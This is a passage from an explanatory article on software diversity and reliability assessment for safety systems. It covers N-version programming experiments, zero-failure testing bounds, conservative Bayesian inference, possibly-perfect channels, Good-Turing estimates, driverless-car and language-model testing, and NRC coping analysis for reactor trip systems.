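|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Half | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 10⁻⁶ |
| None | −10⁻⁶ | 0 |

Because 1 per cent of all demands are hard for B, chance alone would produce an overlap of one in 100, which gives the same result as independence. Reducing the overlap to half only halves the probability of a joint failure. Most of the benefit comes from eliminating the last few shared hard demands.

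The model helps explain why some kinds of diversity should work better than others. If two programs calculate the same trip condition from the same pressure readings, a complicated sequence of readings is likely to be difficult for both, even if they are written in different programming languages. A channel that measures neutron flux receives different inputs in the same accident, so there is less reason to expect the same demands to be difficult for both it and a pressure channel.

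The model doesn't give the size of the overlap. Measuring θ for each method would require many programs written by that method, and a project usually pays for only one or two. Claiming zero overlap requires even more knowledge, because θ_A must be exactly zero wherever θ_B is not. *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of 'Forcing Diversity'* describes the effectiveness of such deliberate differences as an open question. Some assessors therefore look for a bound based on something else, such as the chance that one very simple channel has no faults.

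### Measurements on thousands of programs

The Online Judge, a programming competition website that sets problems and automatically checks solutions from anyone, provided far more program versions than any research budget could pay for. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 of these programs for a single problem, then checked the findings on 89,402 programs for 60 problems.

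With so many programs, they could estimate the difficulty function directly and calculate how often random pairs would fail together. In his thesis on the same collection, van der Meulen reports that unreliable programs failed almost independently. Among reliable programs, a pair that failed only when both programs failed was on average about 100 times less likely to fail undetected than a single program.

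The difference matters because safety systems use reliable programs. If each program in a pair failed on a tenth of demands and the failures were independent, the pair would fail with probability 0.01, a tenfold improvement. If each failed once in 10,000 demands, the pair's failure probability would be 10⁻⁸ under independence, but only 10⁻⁶ with a hundredfold improvement. One possible explanation, which Knight and Leveson suggested in 1986, is that compilers and testing remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer and leave the ones that many people make.

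Van der Meulen found a small extra gain from mixing the programming languages C, C++ and Pascal, and van der Meulen and Revilla judged the gain to be low. This agrees with Preckshot, who ranked language last among the forms of software diversity.

Van der Meulen also describes a project at City University and the University of Bristol in which researchers deliberately inserted faults into programs. Pairs of the altered programs failed together about 10 to 100 times less often than single ones. The 54-fold improvement in Knight and Leveson's data is within the same range. These figures are averages, so the improvement for a particular pair may be less than tenfold.

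The programs in the competition and in Knight and Leveson's experiment were also small, and most of the programmers were students or volunteers. Evidence from commercial software is harder to interpret. Ilir Gashi of City University compared bug reports for four large database products and, according to van der Meulen, found very few bugs that affected more than one product and none that caused failures in more than two. But users report only the failures they notice, and bug reports, like EPRI's records of digital failures, don't include the number of demands. Gashi's results suggest that separately developed products often have different faults, but they don't provide a failure probability for a pair.

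### What both channels still share

Two programs written to the same wrong requirement will both be wrong. If the designers set a pressure limit too high, both programs will trip too late even if they implement it perfectly. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, such demands have θ = 1, meaning that every version fails on them. If the requirements are wrong for one demand in 100,000, no number of versions can bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁵.

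Knight and Leveson's results do not include failures caused by wrong requirements. They used a specification that had already been corrected after an earlier experiment, and the program they checked the answers against implemented the same requirements, so an answer that followed a wrong requirement would have been counted as correct. Peter Bishop surveyed earlier experiments and, according to van der Meulen's summary, found that many faults were similar in different versions, mainly because of the specification or the way people interpreted it.

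Comparing two separate specifications can reveal a mistake in either one. In one project that Knight and Leveson describe, Ramamoorthy and colleagues had two specifications written independently in a formal language and compared them mathematically before programming began. In another, Kelly and Avizienis used three specifications in different languages, but one person wrote all three, so any misunderstanding of the task could appear in each. Even independent authors may start from the same incorrect analysis of how the reactor behaves.

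Shared sensors create a similar limit. If both channels read the same miscalibrated pressure sensors, both programs receive the wrong pressure. Measuring a second quantity helps only if the measurement works differently. Preckshot points out that instruments may measure pressure, water level and flow all by sensing a difference in pressure, so one physical disturbance could affect all three. An accident can also change conditions around the instruments and make their readings misleading. He recommends enough different signals that the plant has another way to detect a serious event.

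Many sensors now contain software. Van der Meulen concluded that these "smart" sensors were more susceptible to common-cause failure than conventional ones, because of their complexity, their controls and the possibility of overloading them with information. Using different sensor models reduces the chance that they all fail together, but it complicates maintenance, and maintenance mistakes can also cause failures.

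### The price of a second version

Writing several versions of a program costs several times as much as writing one, and every later change to the requirements has to go into each version. Supporters once expected to recover some of the money by testing less. Knight and Leveson mention a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists and rely on the vote to make the system reliable.

Another proposal to reduce the effort of testing was to run two versions on many test cases and assume that the output was correct whenever they agreed. This method cannot find a fault that gives both versions the same wrong answer. Di Giandomenico, Masetti and colleagues (2025), in *Using Metamorphic Relations in Redundancy-based Fault/Intrusion Tolerance*, warn that dangerous common failures may also go undetected in redundant systems during operation if the components are not diverse enough.

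Language models have since made programs much cheaper to write. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with generating many versions from one specification. But lower cost doesn't make the versions different. If the same model writes all of them, the same demands may be hard for each, just as separately trained models can make correlated errors.

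Money spent on diverse versions might also achieve more if spent on alternatives such as more thorough testing. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with such alternatives. In that study, by Shimeall and Leveson, extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. This counts against replacing diversity with testing, and also against expecting thorough testing of each version to make their failures independent.

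### Voting and comparison

A diverse system also needs a voter to combine the channels' outputs. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a perfect voter, but a real one can fail and defeat every channel at once. It also needs a rule for whether two slightly different numbers count as agreement. In an experiment before Knight and Leveson's, correct programs appeared to disagree because they rounded their results differently. Knight and Leveson solved this by giving all 27 programmers the same function for comparing numbers, but this meant that the programs all contained that function.

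More frequent comparison can reduce diversity further. In the UCLA flight control study, the programs compared intermediate results as well as final ones, and a program that had failed could recover by copying values from the others. This required all the programs to use matching variables and calculate certain values in a fixed order. Knight and Leveson objected that the designs had become practically identical.

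Allowing either of two channels to trip the reactor also makes false trips more likely. If each channel causes one false trip every ten years, the pair will cause about one every five years. Requiring both channels to agree would prevent most of those, but then the failure of either channel would prevent a necessary trip.

The four-division trip system needs a more complicated arrangement. In *Risk Analysis of Various Design Architectures for High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) consider a design in which the processors that compare readings with their limits run one program in divisions A and C and another in B and D. They warn that diversity makes systems more complex and may not deal with every cause of systematic failure.

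Their layout can be tried with the invented figures used earlier for the four divisions. Any two votes trip the reactor, each division fails to vote on 0.001 of demands for reasons of its own, and each program has a fault that silences its two divisions on one demand in 10,000. If the first program fails, B and D can still supply the two votes. But neither has a spare, so the trip fails if either of them is also out of action, which has a probability of about 0.002. Counting both programs, this contributes

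2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.002 = 4 × 10⁻⁷

The two programs may also fail together. If the second fails on one in ten of the demands on which the first fails, both fail on 10⁻⁵ of demands. That is a tenth of the 10⁻⁴ for a single program in all four divisions, but 25 times the 4 × 10⁻⁷ contributed by one program and one division failing together. Joint software failures would fall to that level only if the second program failed on no more than one in 250 of the demands on which the first fails.

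False trips also become more likely, because each program now controls two votes, enough for a fault in either one to shut down the reactor unnecessarily. The designers could require three votes instead, but then the failure of one program would leave two votes and block every trip.

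## What testing and failure-free operation can bound

Testing two channels separately does not show how often both fail together, but engineers can test the whole system by presenting it with demands and counting how often it fails to trip. They do not need to know why it might fail. If the four-division trip system handles enough realistic demands correctly, that is evidence that the shared fault S is rare or absent. The same evidence applies to every other fault, including those nobody has imagined.

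### From zero failures to an upper limit

Let p be the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system does not act when a randomly chosen demand arrives. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failure is unlikely. Engineers therefore choose a confidence level c, such as 99 per cent, and rule out every p for which such a run would have had a probability below 1 − c. The largest p that remains satisfies

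(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − c

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that p is never larger than −ln(1 − p), gives

p ≤ −ln(1 − c) / n

To claim with 99 per cent confidence that p is at most 10⁻⁴, the engineers need −ln(0.01)/10⁻⁴ = 4.605/10⁻⁴, or about 46,000 demands without a failure. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that each simulated demand takes one minute on a single test rig.

| Claimed limit on p | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence | Time for 99% |
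|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 32 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 320 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 88 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 8,800 years |

The confidence level describes the test rather than the particular system tested. A system with p above 10⁻⁴ would pass the 46,000-demand test less than once in 100 attempts, but that does not make it 99 per cent probable that a particular system that passed is good enough. For example, if a company submitted only bad systems, every system that passed would be bad.

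The BAHAMAS figure of 2.04 × 10⁻⁴ is based on 4,457 failure-free demands. Even if those demands had all come from one program, this formula would give a higher limit, 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 95 per cent confidence.

### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

For a system that runs continuously, the failure rate is measured per hour instead of per demand. Critical aircraft systems are supposed to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. To show this at 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about 3 billion hours (2.996/10⁻⁹) of operation without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running day and night.

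There is a reason to require failure rates as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a critical system fails at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli examined several ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix each fault that testing reveals, then use the trend to predict how reliable the program has become. They applied this to a program from an earlier experiment, whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the number of corrected faults rose from one to six. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft standard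 after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running. For the six programs in that experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

The trend slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In test data for a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that reaching an average of 289 time units between failures took 22 times that average in testing time, and reaching 1,054 took 70 times that average.

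Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to establish a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, assuming that each test took a tenth of a second. A system that receives ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years, but one that receives an input once a month would need only 16 days. They considered the second figure optimistic, because slower systems usually do more work on each input and somebody must also check the answers. Faster testing also helps with a reactor trip system, since real demands are rare, but each demand is a sequence of changing readings that takes much longer than a tenth of a second to simulate.

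Diverse versions do not remove the need for long tests either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently. They would then underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of about a thousand. Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: set a less demanding requirement or stop trying to demonstrate such reliability by experiment.

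Littlewood and Strigini agreed that no method then available could validate such low failure rates for complex software. They also considered mathematical proof, good development practice and experience with similar products, and found that even all of these combined fell far short. Among other things, they recommended designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. The British nuclear industry did this by never assuming a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software.

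Readers often took that figure as a universal limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, replied that they had never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system at England's Sizewell B reactor had needed a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁷, while the one for the proposed UK EPR reactor needed 10⁻⁹.

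### Four conditions on the evidence

The formula holds only if the software stays the same, the demands are independent, the tests contain the same mix of demands as real operation, and somebody notices every failure. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that once computers make long tests practical, doubts about the test equipment and the checking of results become the main limit on what testing can show.

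The test oracle decides whether each response was correct. If it detects only half of the failures, whatever their kind, the limit on p doubles. An oracle that misses one kind of failure completely is much worse, because the test provides no limit for that kind. An oracle built from the mistaken specification at Palo Verde would have had this weakness.

Tests can also miss a serious fault if their mix of demands differs from that in real use. Suppose one real demand in 1,000 comes from a rapid loss of pressure, but only one in 10,000 test demands does. If the program fails on a tenth of these events, its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁴ in real use but only 10⁻⁵ in the tests, so it has a 63 per cent chance of passing all 46,000 tests.

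If engineers can bound the mismatch between tests and service, they can correct for it simply. If no kind of demand is more than ten times as common in service as in the tests, the real p is at most ten times the tested p, so a tested limit of 10⁻⁴ becomes a real limit of 10⁻³. No such factor exists if the tests leave out some kind of demand entirely. Engineers can easily overlook that their tests omit the program's own history. For example, if a rig restarts the computer before each test, they never see how the program behaves after running for six months.

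Similar demands provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If 46,000 tests consist of 460 accident sequences, each repeated 100 times with tiny changes, they may be worth little more than 460 independent tests, which support a limit of only 10⁻². Salako and Zhao (2022) derive limits that allow for doubt about independence in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Later work of this kind found that even small departures from independence can change the result significantly, according to Salako and Muhammad (2025) in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

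### What an update does to the evidence

When developers change a program, the earlier tests were of a different program. The change may have removed a fault, added one or done both. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no upper limit to the damage a bad correction can do, so even a repair made after a failure leaves the program's reliability uncertain. If engineers rely on tests alone, they must start counting failure-free demands from zero again. After 1,000 new demands without a failure, the upper limit on the probability of failure per demand is 4.6 × 10⁻³ at 99 per cent confidence, even if the previous version passed 46,000 demands.

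Engineers can run the original demands again, which takes another 32 days on the rig in the example. The rerun counts as a new test only if the developers did not use those demands to write or adjust the change. A program tuned until it passes a particular set of tests can still do badly on everything else.

Tests of the old version can count as evidence for the new one only if there is an argument that the change did no harm. If reviewers are 99 per cent sure of this, a 1 per cent doubt remains however many tests the old version passed, and only tests of the new version can reduce it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues develop a cautious way to use an old system's failure history to assess its replacement.

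A change in surroundings causes the same difficulty, even if the software is unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car moved to a setting where adverse scenarios make up 9 per cent of driving, down from 14 per cent in the old one. The assessor starts 80 per cent confident in the car. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, confidence reaches 84.4 per cent. Another 1,000 from the old setting raise it to only 89.9 per cent, and further old scenarios would add almost nothing. So the old evidence has some value, but the assessor's assumptions about the two settings limit how much, even though the new setting should be easier.

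### Adding evidence from before the tests

Bayesian inference allows an assessor to combine test results with other evidence, such as a thorough review of the code. The assessor describes the state of knowledge before the tests as a probability distribution over possible values of p, called the prior, and the results then change it. Littlewood and Strigini worked out the case of an observer who begins with a particular form of complete ignorance. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

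t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of another equally long run is therefore only one half.

Few assessors know enough to specify a whole prior, and an arbitrary choice can make a system look safer than the evidence justifies. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then take the least favourable result across every prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program has no fault that could block a trip, and has no opinion on how often it would fail if it did have one. The program then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. Let x be the failure probability of a faulty program, and let u = (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰ be its chance of passing those 1,000 demands. The chance that the program also handles the next 1,000 is

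(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

This is smallest, at 97.4 per cent, when u is about 0.49 and x about 7 × 10⁻⁴, because a much less reliable program would probably have failed already and a much more reliable one would probably keep working. The next table extends this example and compares it with the result for an observer who starts from ignorance.

| Future demands after 1,000 without failure | Least favourable x | Chance of no failure, 90% prior confidence | Chance of no failure, starting from ignorance |
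|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 99.6% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 97.4% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.7% | 9% |

The least favourable x changes from row to row, so a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute. They also give a general solution for assessors who can assign probabilities to several ranges of p, and for tests that include failures.

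If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a program has no faults, the chance of no failure over any period is at least 90 per cent, because a program without faults never fails. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this reasoning to explain aircraft certification. Flight tests may cover about 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights over its lifetime. The tests cannot support a prediction for the whole lifetime, but they may support one for a small fleet's first six months. If that period passes without a failure, the larger record supports a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six months. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, in which developers introduce the cars in stages to limit the early risk while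 evidence accumulates.

The weak point is the starting confidence of 90 per cent. If it is 50 per cent instead, the chance of handling the next 1,000 demands falls from 97.4 to 83 per cent. A good record for the development method does not justify a very high starting confidence. If an assessor starts from ignorance and the method has produced a sufficiently reliable program in ten out of ten projects, the chance of success in the next project is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92 per cent. Charles Brown has never seen delivered code without errors, which suggests an even lower figure for large programs. High confidence that a program has no dangerous faults is easier to defend if the program is very small.

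### A second channel that may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies this idea to a pair of channels. Littlewood had helped assess Sizewell B, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required only to have a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ or lower. The secondary system is much simpler and does not depend on software. An assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no fault that could ever prevent a shutdown. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect".

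Let p_A be the probability that channel A, the complex one, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let q_B be the probability that channel B is not perfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. If both probabilities are known,

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × q_B

With p_A = 10⁻³ and q_B = 10⁻², the limit is 10⁻⁵.

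Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited multiplying failure rates together, but this calculation does not do that, because q_B is not a failure rate. If B were instead known to fail on one demand in 100, those demands could include every demand on which A fails, and the pair would then fail on one demand in 1,000, not one in 100,000.

If B is perfect, it handles every demand correctly, however hard, and if it is imperfect, the calculation already assumes that it fails whenever A does. Suppose there are 100 equally likely versions of B, of which 99 are perfect and one fails whenever A does. With any of the 99, the system never fails, and with the other it fails on 10⁻³ of demands, so the average is 10⁻⁵. An actual plant has only one version of B, so under these assumptions its failure probability is either zero or 10⁻³. The limit of 10⁻⁵ includes the assessor's uncertainty about which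 it is, so it does not guarantee that this plant will fail no more than once in 100,000 demands.

Assessors also don't know p_A and q_B exactly, and one discovery can change their estimates of both. Suppose there is one chance in ten that the designers misunderstood the accident. In that case p_A is 10⁻² and q_B is 10⁻¹, and otherwise both are zero. The averages are 10⁻³ and 10⁻², as before. But the average of the product is 0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹, or 10⁻⁴, which is ten times the product of the averages.

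Littlewood and Rushby therefore add an allowance, C, for causes that affect both channels, such as misunderstood requirements. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, which brings the total in their example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They consider 10⁻⁴ achievable for p_A through testing and for q_B through analysis of a simple design. The product would then be 10⁻⁸, but C would keep the total at about 10⁻⁵.

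An incident on an Airbus A340 in February 2005 shows why Littlewood and Rushby are reluctant to reduce C. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever it rated healthier. That computer issued the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the incident to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which affected the requirements for both the fuel control and the warning system.

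The evidence for q_B can include mathematical proof, testing and review of the requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. If the final testing reveals a single failure in B, the claim of perfection no longer holds, and Littlewood and Rushby would require the developers to replace the whole channel. The same reasoning can apply to a simple run-time monitor that checks a complex component.

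### Failures that have not appeared yet

A test that does produce failures can also indicate how much remains undiscovered. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed a method for this that is now common in ecology and linguistics. Suppose engineers run a system N times and sort its failures into modes. If f₁ is the number of modes that appeared exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next run will show a mode not yet seen is

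f₁ / N

If five failure modes appeared once each in 10,000 runs, the estimated probability that the next run will show a mode not seen before is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. Modes that appeared more than once do not enter the calculation.

The reason becomes clear if the engineers treat each run in turn as the last one and ask whether it showed a failure mode that no other run had shown. Exactly five of the 10,000 runs did. Future runs should show new modes at about the same rate, provided they come from the same mix of inputs.

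The Good-Turing estimate gives the total probability of the unseen failure modes rather than their number, so it avoids a problem with capture-recapture. Capture-recapture estimates how many scenarios two teams have missed, and the result can be far too low if some scenarios are hard to find. A Good-Turing estimate of 0.0005 could mean one unseen mode with that probability or a million much rarer ones that add up to it. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, so the unseen modes could be harmless or much worse than any on the list.

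With only five single appearances, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It can also be zero when some modes remain undiscovered. A mode that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 10,000. For a firmer limit, engineers can freeze their list of modes and then start a new test. If 46,000 new runs show no failure outside the list, the total probability of all unlisted modes is at most 10⁻⁴ at 99 per cent confidence. This bound applies the zero-failure formula to any failure not on the list, so engineers do not need to identify the unlisted modes.

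Marcel Böhme brought this kind of estimate to software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He applied it to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treated each newly observed behaviour, such as running code that no earlier input had reached, as a new species. If new species have become rare, further fuzzing of the same kind is unlikely to find many more.

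The estimate applies to the fuzzer's next input, not to the next demand at a power plant, which may come from a very different mix of inputs. Many fuzzers also change their mix as they run, by making small variations of any input that reveals something new. These variations often reveal the same thing again, so it soon stops counting as something seen only once, and the estimate can fall too quickly.

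These bounds do not apply when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a program fails on exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ possible values of an input. Random tests will almost certainly miss that value. The Good-Turing estimate and the zero-failure limit will correctly give a very low probability of failure on random inputs, but an attacker who has read the code can trigger the failure on the first attempt.

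### Driverless cars and language models

These calculations don't require a written design, so they apply to components trained on data as well as to conventional programs. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. The death rate for human driving in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, developers would need 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

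Commercial fleets can cover such distances much faster than 100 test cars. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by then. The table gives the limit each distance would support if no deaths occurred.

| Miles without a death | Upper limit on deaths per 100 million miles, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
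| 20 million | 15 |
| 100 million | 3.0 |
| 275 million | 1.09 |
| 1 billion | 0.30 |

Even with a perfect record over twenty million miles, the cars could therefore be nearly 14 times as dangerous as human drivers. A much larger total from sunny, carefully mapped cities would still not show how safe the cars are on a snowy motorway, and a fair comparison with human drivers needs data from the same roads. Developers can estimate injury rates from fewer miles because injuries are more common than deaths, but to limit the death rate this way, they also need to know how often crashes that injure someone are fatal.

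Simulation can provide far more miles, but they don't count as real driving. A simulator contains only the situations that its designers have recorded or thought of, so the test still depends on an incomplete list. Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, which would support a limit of about 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles if they were equivalent to real driving.

Software updates further weaken the record. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) studied how often human drivers had to take over from Waymo's cars during 51 months of public road tests, in which Waymo updated the software. The trend can show improvement, but not all the miles were driven with the current software. Zhao and colleagues also found that conservative Bayesian inference could substantially reduce the mileage needed if the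 design gave strong reasons to expect safety before road testing. Such reasons are hardest to find for the learned parts of a car, because they have no written design from which to argue that faults are unlikely.

For language models, the main difficulty is the number of uses. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 randomly chosen requests and finds no dangerous answer. The upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers, at 95 per cent confidence, is 3 × 10⁻⁴ per request. If users then send a billion requests of the same kind, the test result is consistent with as many as 300,000 dangerous answers.

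In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare dangerous answers from a test with fewer requests than the model will receive in use. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that usually gets a safe answer can occasionally get a dangerous one. For each test request, they estimate the probability of a dangerous answer, even if none has appeared. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows, and extend the trend. They report useful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they tested.

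Forecasting from a trend in test results extracts more information from each test than counting failures does, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing beyond the data. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to extending reliability trends to aircraft software. The forecast also assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones. Users who want a dangerous answer will keep rewording a request until one version works, so testing with random requests can greatly understate how often they succeed.

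## How nuclear regulators treat failures that nobody can list

Tests can limit how often software fails, but engineers can also limit the harm when it does. In a coping analysis, they assume that the software fails in every division at once and calculate whether the plant stays within its safety limits. If the plant does, they don't need to know which fault caused the failure or how likely it was.

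The NRC has relied on this kind of analysis for digital protection systems since 1993. Its reviewers now follow *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), better known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, Revision 9. In this guidance, the NRC accepts that nobody can fully test digital systems or know all the ways they can fail, except for a few relatively simple designs. Reviewers therefore have to consider faults that design analysis cannot identify as well as those it can. Applicants do not have to follow the guidance, but they must explain how any other approach meets the regulations.

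### A missed trip, second by second

Suppose the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop. As the generators lose water, they remove less heat from the reactor, so the reactor coolant gets hotter and its pressure rises. The trip system should shut down the reactor when the water level falls below a limit, but the analysis assumes that none of the system's four divisions signals a shutdown. The times in the table are invented.

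| Seconds after the pumps stop | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 | The water level falls below the trip limit, and no division votes |
| 45 | The level falls below a lower limit set in a separate backup |
| 50 | The backup has released the control rods |
| 120 | Without a trip, the pressure would damage the coolant system, on pessimistic assumptions |
| 200 | Without a trip, the pressure would damage the coolant system, on realistic assumptions |

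The backup is a diverse actuation system, which uses different equipment to start the same protective action or an adequate substitute. It releases the rods 70 seconds before any damage, even under the pessimistic assumptions. The applicant must also show that whatever disables the main system is unlikely to disable the backup.

If the plant has no such backup, the operators have to trip the reactor by hand. Suppose that in simulator trials the slowest crew needs 100 seconds after the level crosses the limit to notice and confirm that no trip has occurred and press the trip button. The rods then drop 130 seconds after the pumps stop, which is 10 seconds too late on the pessimistic assumptions but leaves 70 seconds to spare on the realistic ones.

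The NRC allows realistic assumptions, which it calls best-estimate methods, about the reactor's starting power, temperature and pressure, and about equipment that the failure does not affect. It allows them because it classes common-cause failures of digital systems as beyond the design basis, a term for accidents judged too unlikely to consider fully in the design. This classification is in tension with the NRC's own view that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are.

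Applicants must show the NRC, through a human factors evaluation, that operator action is feasible and reliable in each event. The NRC sets no standard number of minutes for operators to act. The wiring from the trip button should join the circuit downstream of the four computers, or the fault could block the operators as well. The operators also need displays that do not depend on those computers.

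A partial failure can be worse than a failure of all four divisions. If an emergency cooling system starts in only one division but falsely reports that it has started fully, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started. Software may also act when it should not. Analysts treat an unwanted action as the start of a separate event and do not combine it with another accident.

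The limits the plant must stay within depend on the event. For events that can be expected at some point, such as the loss of feedwater pumps, any release of radiation must stay within 10 per cent of the dose guideline and the coolant system must remain intact. In a rarer and more severe accident, the release may reach the full guideline value, but the containment must also hold. Applicants repeat the calculation separately for each event in the plant's accident analysis.

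A coping analysis therefore depends on a list of accidents instead of a list of software faults, because the list of accidents is much shorter and engineers can check it against the physics of the plant. They also have to know how the equipment is connected. They divide the system into blocks, such as a computer or a network, and assume that a failure inside one block does not spread to others. The guidance lets reviewers assume that diverse blocks work as designed. An unnoticed data link between the trip computers and the backup would undermine both assumptions. Even separate channels sometimes fail on the same demand.

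### The options for an applicant

In the example, the reactor coolant system would be damaged if neither the backup nor the operators acted. An applicant in that position can add protection or give the NRC a reason not to assume the failure. The table applies the main options to the four-division system.

| Option | What the applicant must show | Application to the four divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity inside the system | Each diverse part can do the whole job without relying on shared components | Some divisions would need a different program |
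| Testing | The outputs are correct for every combination and sequence of inputs | Impractical if the program uses past readings |
| Another justified measure | Which causes the measure deals with, and why it works | Depends on identifying the causes |
| Diverse backup | The backup is unlikely to share the failure and acts in time | A second system, or operators with separate controls |
| Acceptable consequences | The plant stays within its limits despite the failure | Depends on the margin in each accident |
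| Risk assessment | The added risk is small, or the safeguards are adequate for its size | Depends on how often the reactor needs a trip and on the other protection |

The arrangement described earlier, with one program in divisions A and C and another in B and D, could qualify as internal diversity because either pair can supply the two votes needed for a trip. To qualify, the pairs could not share a power supply, data bus or maintenance tool whose failure would disable both. If the applicant meets all the conditions, the reviewer can eliminate the common-cause failure "from further consideration". This regulatory decision does not mean that the probability of failure is zero. In the earlier calculation with invented figures, the two programs failed together on one demand in 100,000.

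Only very simple devices can meet the conditions for testing. Testers must try every possible combination of inputs, every sequence of inputs and every path through the logic, and compare all the outputs with answers prepared in advance. A device with eight on/off inputs has 256 combinations and 65,536 ordered pairs of combinations, which a test rig can easily run. The hypothetical trip program that uses past readings has far too many cases to test. A long run of random tests does not qualify under this option, even though it can give a useful limit on the failure probability.

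At the industry's request, the NRC added an example of another justified measure, a watchdog that puts the equipment in a safe state without depending on the system's software. Such a watchdog can deal with a program that stops for any reason. But if the program keeps running and calculates the wrong answer, as the Palo Verde calculators would have done, an ordinary watchdog will not respond.

For less important equipment, applicants can rely on the quality of the design, the development process and operating experience to argue that a common-cause failure is sufficiently unlikely. They can't do this for a reactor trip system. The NRC contrasts a trip system with the control room chiller. If the chiller fails, staff have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary.

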